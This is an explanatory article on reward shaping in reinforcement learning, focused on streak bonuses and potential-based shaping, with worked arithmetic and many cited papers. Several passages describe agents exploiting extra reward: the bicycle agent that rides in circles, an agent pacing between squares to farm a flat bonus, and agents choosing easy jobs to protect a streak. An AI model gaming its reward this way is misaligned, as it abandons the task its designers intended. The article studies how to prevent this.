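# Streak bonuses and other shaping terms in reinforcement learning: how extra reward speeds learning and how it distorts behaviour

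## Rewards, sparse tasks and extra reward terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. The designer writes a rule that assigns rewards to events, and a learning algorithm makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, in the later stages of their training, language models. When the task itself gives reward too rarely for the agent to learn from, designers often add reward for something easier to achieve. One example is a streak bonus, which gives extra reward for consecutive successes.

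### The basic terms

In a simple example, a robot must cross a five-by-five grid of squares from one corner to a door in the opposite corner. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here is the square the robot occupies. An action is one of the four moves to a neighbouring square. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the choice can be random, as in "go north with probability 0.7, otherwise east". After every move the robot receives a reward, which is 1 if the move reaches the door and 0 otherwise. This is the task reward, which defines what the designer wants done. An episode is one attempt, which starts in the corner and ends when the robot reaches the door or a limit on the number of moves.

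Reward that comes later counts for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the return is the discounted total:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route of eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, while a route of twenty moves has a return of about 0.14. The robot therefore gets a higher return by taking fewer moves, even though the designer added no reward for speed.

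The value V of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. The value Q of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is two moves from the door and its policy always takes a shortest route. Then V is 0.9. Q is also 0.9 for a step towards the door, but it is 0.9³, or 0.729, for a step away, because the robot then needs four moves in all. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is 0 for the step towards the door and −0.171 for the step away. If the policy moved the robot at random, V would be much lower and the step towards the door would have a positive advantage.

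An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and a task can have many optimal policies. On the empty grid, seventy routes reach the door in eight moves, and policies that take any of them are equally good.

Researchers call the whole set-up a Markov decision process. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists its components as the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the discount factor, the starting states and the reward function. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. This condition matters for any reward that depends on past successes.

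### Why sparse reward is hard

On the small grid, a robot that moves at random soon reaches the door and can start learning from there. In a much larger building, with the door fifty moves away and every episode ending after 200 moves, random behaviour might succeed only once in 10,000 episodes. The task reward is then sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, so an untrained agent rarely receives it.

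On average, the robot makes about two million moves for each success. It has a 37 per cent chance of no success in the first 10,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance of none in the first 30,000. If it updates its policy after every hundred episodes, 99 per cent of updates use only failed episodes.

The arithmetic of an update shows why those batches are nearly worthless. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each move shifts that estimate towards a target:

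target = r + γ × (highest estimated Q in the next state)

If all the estimates start at zero, a move in a failed episode has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, which equals the current estimate, so nothing changes. Methods that adjust the policy directly also learn nothing, because they weight each action by its return or its estimated advantage, and these are zero too. As Devidze describes, an agent that receives no reward signal cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random until it happens to find a reward. In principle a failure does carry information, since the robot has found 200 moves that do not lead through the door. A designer can use a little of this information by starting the estimates high, so that each unrewarded move loses value and untried moves look better by comparison.

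The robot learns little even from a success. Suppose it reaches the door in 180 moves when 50 would have been enough. A method that credits the whole episode makes all 180 moves more likely, including the detours. The simplest form of Q-learning, by contrast, raises only the estimate for the last move, and the estimate for the move before that stays at zero until the robot makes that move again. Even if these updates doubled the success rate, the next success would still take 5,000 episodes on average.

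Designers accept sparse rewards because they are easy to specify correctly. A designer can give one point for reaching the door without knowing how the agent should get there. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, observes that most problems have an obvious natural reward of this kind, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem. However, learning from these rewards is slow.

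### Shaping terms

A shaping term is any extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward during training to speed up learning. In the large building, the designer might give the robot 0.01 for each move that brings it nearer to the door and subtract 0.01 for each move that takes it farther away. Nearly all of the 200 moves in a failed episode now produce a nonzero reward, so the robot can begin to learn the right direction long before it first reaches the door. Over a complete trip, the extra reward adds up to 0.5 before discounting, compared with 1 for reaching the door.

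Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the training reward as R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping term. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer judges its performance on R alone. This definition excludes methods that replace the task reward and methods that change the learning algorithm or the order of the tasks without changing the reward.

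The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), a popular science magazine article, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how a trainer with food and a toy clicker could shape an animal's behaviour "almost as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". For example, to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first clicks and feeds it for any movement, then only for turning to the cupboard, then only for coming nearer, and finally only for bringing its nose close to the handle. Skinner thought a beginner would need no more than five minutes. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) identifies this article as the first use of the term in print, though Skinner and two students had already used the method to train a pigeon to bowl in 1943. Psychologists now define shaping as the reinforcement of successive approximations to a target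 behaviour, the wording that Fernandez (2020) uses in *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*.

Researchers in reinforcement learning borrowed the word "shaping" from animal training. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, note that they sometimes use it as animal trainers do, but more often only for methods that combine the shaping signal and the environment's own reward into a single number. This narrower use can leave out the trainer's changing standard. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding a turn of the head once the dog has learned to walk to the cupboard, but many shaping terms in reinforcement learning stay fixed and keep rewarding the early steps long after the agent has mastered them.

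The main kinds of shaping term differ in the event that triggers the payment:

- A progress term pays when the agent gets closer to success by some measure, and usually charges it for slipping back.
- A milestone bonus pays once, when the agent first reaches an intermediate goal such as picking up a key.
- A per-step term pays or charges at every step on which some condition holds, for instance that a walking robot is still upright.
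- A novelty bonus pays for states that the agent has seldom visited.
- A streak bonus pays for successes in a row, and starts again from nothing after a failure.

Progress terms are still used. *Tev* (2026) applies one to long tasks for AI agents, with a score that reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the checking program accepts the finished work. Any successful attempt therefore outscores any failed one, and failed attempts are still scored by how far they got. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common form of novelty bonus, which counts visits to each state and gives more reward for states with lower counts. The bonus therefore shrinks automatically as the agent explores its surroundings.

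The effect of an extra reward term also depends on how often the agent can receive it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate, although it can still change which course of action earns the most reward. Per-step bonuses are riskier in tasks that end, because an agent may earn more by delaying the end. For example, a robot that received 0.01 for every step it spent within sight of the door would have an incentive to stay there instead of going through it.

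A shaping term can speed learning, change what the agent learns, or do both. Bahrpeyma describes the best-known case, from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and rode in circles to collect that reward repeatedly. Failures like this led Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to work out which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged. Skinner had seen the same problem in how parents respond to children. A busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice rewards loudness, whether or not she means to, and the child gets louder as she gets used to each new level.

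### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

The effect of a shaping term depends partly on how long the learning algorithm keeps its experience. An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience that its current policy has gathered, so it discards old episodes once an update has changed the policy. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from experience that earlier or entirely different policies produced. It usually keeps this experience in a replay buffer as a set of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state.

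DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. For each update, it draws a random batch of transitions from the replay buffer and moves its estimates towards the Q-learning target. It computes this target with an older copy of the network to keep the target steady.

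A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates V. It acts in several copies of the environment at once for a short stretch, then makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and the others less likely. It is on-policy, so it discards the data after each update.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is also on-policy and usually has an actor and a critic. It trains on each fresh batch several times to get more out of the data. These repeated updates could move the policy too far from the one that gathered the data, so PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio, often about 20 per cent either way.

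DQN can reuse a rare success for longer than PPO can. With common settings, DQN keeps one million transitions in its buffer and draws a batch of 32 after every fourth move. In the large building, the buffer then covers the last 5,000 episodes, and while the robot still moves at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that the buffer contains no success. When a success occurs, DQN draws its final transition about eight times on average before newer data replace it. PPO would use the same transition in a few passes straight after the success and then discard it.

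## What a streak bonus pays for

In the simplest form of streak bonus, a success that follows k consecutive successes earns a reward of v + βk, where v is the task reward for a success and β is the bonus for each earlier success in the streak. A failure earns nothing and resets k to 0. An agent that succeeds three times, fails once and then succeeds twice receives v, v + β, v + 2β, 0, v and v + β.

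There are few published examples. In *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a program learning to operate desktop software received a streak bonus for choosing the right type of action several times in a row. *Speed and accuracy in a visual motion discrimination task* (2012) describes an older case from animal research, in which a rat's reward increased with each correct answer in a row and returned to the smallest amount after an error, so that random guessing would bring little reward.

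### How the bonus grows with reliability

A run of L successes contains one success at each streak length from 0 to L − 1, so the bonus for the whole run is

β(0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) = βL(L − 1)/2

One run of ten successes earns a bonus of 45β, while two runs of five earn 20β in total. The bonus therefore depends on the order of successes and failures as well as their number.

To find the average bonus, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The current streak is at least j long if the last j attempts all succeeded, which has probability pʲ. The average streak length is the sum of these probabilities, p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p). The agent collects the bonus only if the next attempt also succeeds, so the average bonus per attempt is

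βp²/(1 − p)

The slope of this formula, β(2p − p²)/(1 − p)², measures how much extra bonus the agent gains from a small improvement in p.

| Success probability p | Average bonus per attempt | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001β | 0.02β |
| 0.1 | 0.011β | 0.23β |
| 0.5 | 0.5β | 3β |
| 0.9 | 8.1β | 99β |
| 0.95 | 18.05β | 399β |

The task reward averages vp per attempt, so its slope is v at every p. If β is a tenth of v, the bonus adds about 2 per cent to the incentive to improve at p = 0.1. The incentive from the bonus equals that from the task reward at about p = 0.7 and is ten times as strong at p = 0.9.

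A streak bonus thus does almost nothing for an agent that has yet to find its first success. That success earns v and no bonus, because k is still 0. A robot that reaches the door once in 10,000 episodes does so twice in a row about once in 100 million pairs of episodes. The bonus begins to matter when the agent already succeeds fairly often, and from then on it mainly rewards reliability. This suited the rat experimenters. On a task with two possible answers, a guesser averages 0.5β in bonus, and an animal that is right 90 per cent of the time averages 8.1β, about sixteen times as much. With a flat reward, the reliable animal would earn less than twice as much as the guesser.

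The same arithmetic makes some attempts matter much more than others. At streak length k, a success earns v + βk and raises the reward for every later success in the run. An agent with p = 0.9 can expect nine more successes before its next failure, so the difference between succeeding and failing is worth v + βk + 9β(k + 1). With v = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 1.9 just after a failure and 11.9 after ten successes. *Speed and accuracy in a visual motion discrimination task* notes that, under the rats' reward schedule, the stakes of a trial were high after a long winning streak.

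The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that only a failure resets the streak. Both assumptions often fail in practice. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in one long stretch of attempts and 10 per cent of the time in another of equal length. Its overall success rate is 50 per cent, but its average bonus is about 4.1β, eight times what an agent with a steady 50 per cent rate would earn. If the streak also resets at the start of each episode and an episode has ten attempts, an agent with p = 0.9 averages 2.8β per attempt instead of 8.1β, because it spends much of each episode rebuilding the streak.

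### An easy attempt and a hard one

Rewarding reliability is harmless if the agent can become reliable only by getting better at the task. Often it can also become reliable by choosing easier work. Suppose that before each attempt the agent picks either an easy job worth 1, at which it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, or a hard job worth 2, at which it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The hard job is better for the task, with an average of 1.2 per attempt against 0.95. With the bonus, the averages become:

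always easy: 0.95 + 18.05β

always hard: 1.2 + 0.9β

Always choosing the easy job earns more once β exceeds 0.25/17.15, or about 0.0146. At that point, each step of the streak adds about 1.5% of the value of an easy success. Such a small bonus can reverse the ranking because the streak length multiplies it, and an agent that always chooses the easy job has an average streak of 19.

If the designer caps the streak count at k = 5, the break-even value of β rises to about 0.077. Discounting also raises it, because much of the benefit of a streak comes later. With no cap and a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt, the break-even value is about 0.051.

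These figures are for agents that always make the same choice. An agent that knows its streak length can do better by switching. The average immediate reward is 0.95(1 + βk) for the easy job and 0.6(2 + βk) for the hard job, so the easy job gives more when k is above about 0.714/β. Without a cap, this happens at a long enough streak for any positive β. For β = 0.01, it happens once the streak reaches 72.

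An agent that looks ahead switches much earlier, because the easy job is also more likely to keep the streak going. With β = 0.01 and no discounting, the policy with the highest average reward takes the hard job up to a streak of ten and the easy job from eleven onwards. Fewer than one run in 250 gets that far, so the average task reward falls only from 1.2 to 1.193. If the designer doubles this nearly harmless bonus to β = 0.02, the best policy switches after two successes and the average task reward drops to 0.995, which wipes out most of the hard job's advantage.

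The best policy also takes its risks right after a failure, when it has no streak to lose. A supervisor would see ambitious attempts after mistakes and cautious ones after successes, a pattern unrelated to the merits of the two jobs.

### Reward that depends on history

The switching policy requires the agent to know k, and many agents do not. For those agents, the reward violates the Markov condition. In the grid example, the final step through the door earns a reward of v after a failure and v + 7β after seven successes, even though the robot makes the same move from the same square.

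Without access to k, Q-learning treats this difference as noise and learns an average, which shifts during training. When the robot succeeds half the time, its mean streak is 1 and the average reward for a success is about v + β. At a 90 per cent success rate, that reward rises to about v + 9β. The next attempt starts from the same corner after a success or a failure, so the part of the Q-learning target that covers future rewards is the same in both cases. The estimates therefore also leave out the benefit of continuing a streak. A method that sums rewards over many attempts does capture this benefit, though with a lot of noise.

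The simplest fix is to include the streak length, k, in the state. Dong and colleagues gave their program a screenshot, the task description and five numbers: the pointer position, the step count, two codes for the part of the screen, and whether a mouse button was pressed. They did not include the streak length, and the step count gives only an upper limit on it.

A reward machine makes the repair systematic. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small automaton with a finite number of internal states. Events in the environment move it from one internal state to another, and the current internal state determines how it rewards the agent's next step. Their main example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state, in which entering the office earns no reward. When the robot reaches the coffee,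 the machine moves to a "has coffee" state, in which entering the office earns a reward of 1. The reward depends on history if the agent's state includes only the robot's position, but it is Markov if that state also includes the machine's internal state. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, note that standard algorithms such as Q-learning and PPO then work without modification.

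For a streak bonus capped at 5, the machine needs six states, numbered 0 to 5. In state i, a success earns a reward of v + βi and moves the machine to state i + 1, or leaves it in state 5 if it is already there. A failure gives no reward and returns the machine to state 0. On a grid of 25 squares, the agent has 150 combined states to learn about instead of 25. It doesn't have to visit them all separately, because the designer knows the machine's rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these rules to work out, from a single real step through the door, what the reward would have been at every streak length. They call the results counterfactual experiences, and off-policy algorithms can learn from them.

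An uncapped streak does not fit into a reward machine, because a finite number of states cannot count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the automaton. Bester and colleagues also observe that a maximum episode length bounds every counter, so the environment and automaton together form an ordinary Markov decision process. But their automaton can check only whether a counter is zero. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) calculate that these designs need a number of states or counters proportional to M to represent a rule that changes at the Mth event. Their paper, *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, proposes a machine that stores the number itself. For a plain streak bonus, adding the streak length k to the agent's observations gives the same result.

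Donnelly and colleagues also tested how much the hidden memory matters. Their agents used Q-learning to visit four letters on a grid in the right order, while a separate monitor tracked progress and paid the reward. Over 1,000 episodes, agents that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed consistently, even without rewards for intermediate steps. An agent that could not see it failed to learn reliably. Hiding the streak length should do less damage, because the door remains the right destination at every value of k, whereas in the letter task history determines whether a move is right or wrong. An agent that cannot see the streak length loses the ability to predict the bonus and protect the streak.

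Errors in detecting success also cause difficulty, because a single missed success resets the streak. If a sensor misses 5 per cent of the successes of an agent with p = 0.95, the average bonus falls from 18.05β to about 8.4β. Parac and colleagues note that real sensors rarely detect events perfectly, and they have the agent keep a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that it knows the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) addresses the related case of noisy rewards.

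### Capped and multiplicative versions

Reward can grow with the streak in other ways, so the table compares the linear formula with a capped version and two multiplicative ones. The last column shows when an agent that always takes the easy job overtakes one that always takes the hard job in total undiscounted reward.

| Version | Payment for a success after k others | Bonus for ten in a row when v = 1 | Easy job overtakes when |
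|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | v + βk | 45β | β > 0.0146 |
| Capped at 5 | v + β × min(k, 5) | 35β | β > 0.077 |
| Scaled by value | v(1 + βk) | 45β | β > 0.0154 |
| Geometric | v × cᵏ | (c¹⁰ − 1)/(c − 1) − 10 | c > 1.012 |

A cap reduces the bonus only slightly over a run of ten, but it makes a large difference for a reliable agent. At p = 0.9, the slope of the average bonus is about 14β with the cap and 99β without it. As p approaches 1, the capped slope never exceeds 20β, while the uncapped slope grows without limit. The cap also keeps the reward machine small.

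Scaling the bonus by the value of the job does little to fix the easy-versus-hard problem. It makes the immediate bonus favour the hard job at every streak length, in the same proportion as the task reward does, but the break-even value of β barely changes because most of the easy job's advantage comes from preserving the streak. Taking back the accumulated bonus after a failure, with the right allowance for discounting, does remove the preference for the easy job.

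The geometric version multiplies the reward by c for every success in the run. The average reward is vp(1 − p)/(1 − cp), which is finite only while cp is below 1. With c = 1.1, the average reward of an agent that succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time keeps rising as long as training continues without a reset. The fiftieth success in a row earns 107 times as much as the first, compared with 5.9 times for a linear bonus with β = 0.1 and v = 1. Rewards on such different scales are hard for a neural network to estimate. Dong and colleagues used a geometric rule for a penalty, in which 3, 9 and 21 points are subtracted for the third, fourth and fifth identical actions in a row.

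A factor below 1 reverses the incentive. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a factor to discourage language models from repeatedly rechecking a mathematical answer they have already found. The method splits the model's reasoning wherever it commits to an answer. The first segment to reach the correct answer gets full credit, each further correct segment in a row gets a fixed fraction of the credit before it, down to a minimum, and a wrong segment resets the count. If the fraction were one half and there were no minimum, a run of ten correct segments would earn about 2 units and two runs of five about 3.9. On its own, this rule would reward a model for abandoning the right answer and finding it again, but the method also gives wrong segments negative credit, which helps offset that incentive.

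### Streaks as scores and as difficulty settings

Researchers who train robot hands often report consecutive successes as a measure of performance without giving extra reward for them, so the streak does not by itself affect what the agent learns. In *DeXtreme* (2022), a robot hand turns a cube towards a randomly chosen orientation and receives a new target whenever the cube comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). The hand's score is the number of targets it reaches before it drops the cube or gets stuck for more than 80 seconds.

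*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of score for a robot arm and hand that move objects to target positions. Every success earns the same fixed reward, regardless of how many came before it. But episodes end at the first failure, or when the robot reaches a maximum number of successes, which creates an incentive much like that of a streak bonus. If the maximum is ignored, an agent with success probability p averages p/(1 − p) successes per episode, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 19 at p = 0.95. Under this rule, an agent facing the easy and hard jobs would earn 19 per episode from the easy one and 3 from the hard one, without any bonus. This is not a distortion in *DexPBT*, because the paper's stated objective is the largest number of consecutive successes.

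Streak scores vary widely from trial to trial. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) lists ten trials of one policy for turning a block, with 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 successes. The mean is 18.8 and the median 13, about what chance would produce if every attempt had a 95 per cent probability of success. A later re-run of that baseline averaged only 4.0. If the robot had earned a linear streak bonus in the first set of trials, the two longest runs would have earned 68 per cent of the total bonus with 48 per cent of the successes. An algorithm trained with this bonus would have to learn despite the same variation.

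The consecutive-success score also magnifies small differences between reliable agents. *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trained robot hands with exploratory movements modelled on the way human fingers move together. In a simulated tool-handling task, this method averaged 10.6 consecutive successes, against 7.9 with independent random movements of each joint. In the DeXtreme cube task, it averaged 12.3 against 8.8. If every attempt had the same chance of success and episodes ran until the first failure, the tool-handling result would correspond to a rise in that chance from about 89 to 91 per cent. Results are even harder to compare between papers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 methods for robot hands and found that only 70 of the papers reported the number of trials behind a success rate. Papers on turning objects in the hand mostly use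 the 0.4-radian tolerance or a tighter one, but differ in when they stop a trial.

Streaks can also set the difficulty of the next task in a curriculum, a planned progression from easier tasks to harder ones. Petrenko and colleagues begin by accepting any placement within 7.5 centimetres of the target. They check the policy periodically and multiply the tolerance by 0.9 whenever the policy is achieving more than three consecutive successes, until the tolerance reaches 1 centimetre after twenty reductions. Unlike a streak bonus, the loose early tolerance gives the agent successes to learn from.

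In *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Salt and Gallagher (2025) use the streak to control how fast the difficulty changes. Their agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. A separate model estimates the agent's probability of reaching each goal, and the algorithm picks goals whose probabilities fall within a set band. After a success, the band moves towards less likely goals by a step proportional to αˢ, where s is the current streak. With α = 1.1, a streak of ten makes the step about 2.6 times as large as it would be with no streak. A long streak leads to harder goals and a lower chance of the next reward, whereas a streak bonus increases the reward for the next success.

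## Potential-based shaping: extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

A streak bonus worth only 1.5 per cent of an easy success can be enough to make an agent give up harder, more valuable work. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward never changes the best policy in this way. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is usually a guess at how close the state is to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping term

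F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Roughly speaking, the agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back. Every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This property is policy invariance.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ. Its discounted total of shaping terms is

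[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every other state between the first and the last drops out in the same way, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer can remove it by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

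The argument works from any state, so shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Shaping also preserves the gap between a suboptimal policy's return and the best possible return, so a policy that is 0.05 below the best before shaping is still 0.05 below it afterwards.

For example, suppose a robot moves through a corridor with three states: square A, square B and a door. From A it can wait or move to B. From B it can go back to A or step through the door, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(door) = 0.

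| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Q without shaping | Q with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wait in A | 0 | −0.02 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| B to door | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.32 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Both Q-values in A fall by 0.2 and both in B fall by 0.5. A robot that walks straight from A to the door receives a discounted shaping reward of 0.25 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.2. A robot that paces between A and B forever loses 0.038 on each round trip, and its discounted total is also −0.2.

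If the agent instead gets a flat bonus of 0.3 for each move from A to B, with no penalty for going back, pacing between A and B forever earns 1.58, more than the 1.2 it earns by going directly to the door.

### What other forms can and cannot guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping term depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and is not a difference of potentials, then it makes a worse policy look optimal for some combination of transition probabilities and task rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as a task that exploits the bonus. A designer who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the task rewards can therefore be sure of preserving the best policy only by using a difference of potentials, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

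The converse still allows useful shaping terms that do not come from a potential, as Bahrpeyma explains. If the corridor had a one-way gate between A and B, the robot could collect the flat bonus of 0.3 only once. Walking straight to the door would remain the best policy, so a designer who knows about the gate could use the bonus safely.

Information gathered during training can serve the same purpose. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus at each step, so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse with the bonus. According to Bahrpeyma, the method's guarantee requires training to settle on stable policies, a condition that potential-based shaping does not need.

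### Endings and time limits

The potential of the last state can change the best policy if the designer leaves it in the sum of rewards. In an example from Grześ (2017), *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses between two moves that both end the episode. One earns a task reward of 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. The other earns no task reward but leads to a state with a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the move with no task reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

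Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping term on the final move. This doesn't solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum. He instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends in, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The shaping term on the last move then subtracts any potential the agent has built up.

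This rule still applies when there is only one terminal state. If the door in the corridor had a potential of 0.5, a robot that arrived after n moves would keep an extra 0.5γⁿ, which is a bonus for speed. A negative potential would reward delay.

When an episode runs out of time, the right potential for its last state depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. Grześ treats the state at the time limit as terminal, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also set its potential to zero. This is correct if the limit is part of the task, so that nothing after it counts. Often, however, the limit is only a convenience for training, and the algorithm uses its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would have followed. The state should then keep its usual potential, because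 an accurate estimate already includes −Φ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the usual potential at the time limit in navigation tasks with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99. The leftover at that limit is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 per cent, of the largest potential, but with γ = 1 it would not shrink.

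Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), for example, leaves non-zero potentials at the end of episodes. If the final potential were always zero, two failed episodes would have the same shaped return even if one came much closer to the goal, so the return wouldn't favour the closer attempt.

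### Changing potentials and novelty bonuses

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives if each potential enters the sum at the value it had when the agent arrived in that state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. Suppose the designer raises Φ(B) from 0.5 to 0.8 while the robot is in B. The shaping reward for arriving used 0.5, so the shaping reward for leaving must subtract 0.5. If it subtracted 0.8, the two terms would not cancel. The potentials must stay within fixed bounds or, in episodic tasks, be zero at the end of each episode. They do not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

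When the potential changes during training, a replay buffer still holds shaping terms computed from old versions. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only one of the two potentials in a stored transition invalidates the proof. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train the potential on a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. After each round of training, they update every shaping term in the buffer by recomputing both potentials. The agent therefore learns from one fixed potential at a time, although its learning target moves each time the potential changes. They also keep the potential below 0.9, while the goal reward is 1, so that the final step to the goal still earns a positive reward.

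Novelty bonuses are harder to fit into this form, because they depend on everything the agent has visited. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay such a bonus as usual until the last step of an episode and then subtract the total, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on its first three steps and finishes on the fourth loses

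1/0.9³ + (1/2)/0.9² + (1/3)/0.9 = 2.36

on that last step. This is more than the 1.83 it received, because the deduction comes later and so counts for less in the return.

The conversion works only if episodes end and the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors meet the second condition, but empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's future actions have a lot of influence, does not.

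One large deduction at the end of an episode can teach an agent that the last states are bad, even when they are close to the goal. Forbes and colleagues tested a second version, which also subtracts the running average of the bonus at every step before the last. Their agents used PPO in a small grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the strongest bonus tested, the averaged version converged after about 1.3 million steps and then needed 51 steps per episode. The unconverted bonus took 6.1 million steps to converge and ended at 62 steps per episode. Neither the version without averaging nor an agent with no bonus converged. Both conversions have the same guarantee, so the difference came from how well PPO could learn from each. With the weakest bonus, the unconverted version converged first, though to slightly longer routes.

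Bahrpeyma describes a later generalisation in which the designer can deduct each bonus at any point after giving it, all at once or in parts, as long as none of it remains when the episode ends. For example, the designer can deduct a streak bonus when the streak breaks.

### A streak bonus with repayment

Once the state includes the streak length k, a potential that depends on k is a fixed function of the state, and the original theorem applies. Let

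Φ = βk(k − 1)/2

which is the total bonus for a run of k successes. With γ = 1, a success that extends the streak from k to k + 1 earns

βk(k + 1)/2 − βk(k − 1)/2 = βk

This is exactly the ordinary streak bonus. A failure returns the agent to k = 0, where the potential is zero, so the shaping term is −βk(k − 1)/2, which cancels all the bonus earned during the run. The end of the episode has the same effect because the terminal potential is also zero.

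For example, suppose an agent succeeds four times, fails once and then succeeds three times before the episode ends. The shaping terms are 0, β, 2β, 3β, −6β, 0, β and −β. The last term combines a bonus of 2β for the final success with a deduction of 3β, the total bonus for the second run. The terms sum to zero, whereas the ordinary streak bonus would have totalled 9β.

The ordinary bonus can change the best policy because a failure doesn't take it back. An agent that succeeds twice and then fails is back at a streak length of 0 but has gained β. Without discounting, potential-based terms never give an agent a net gain for leaving a state and returning to it.

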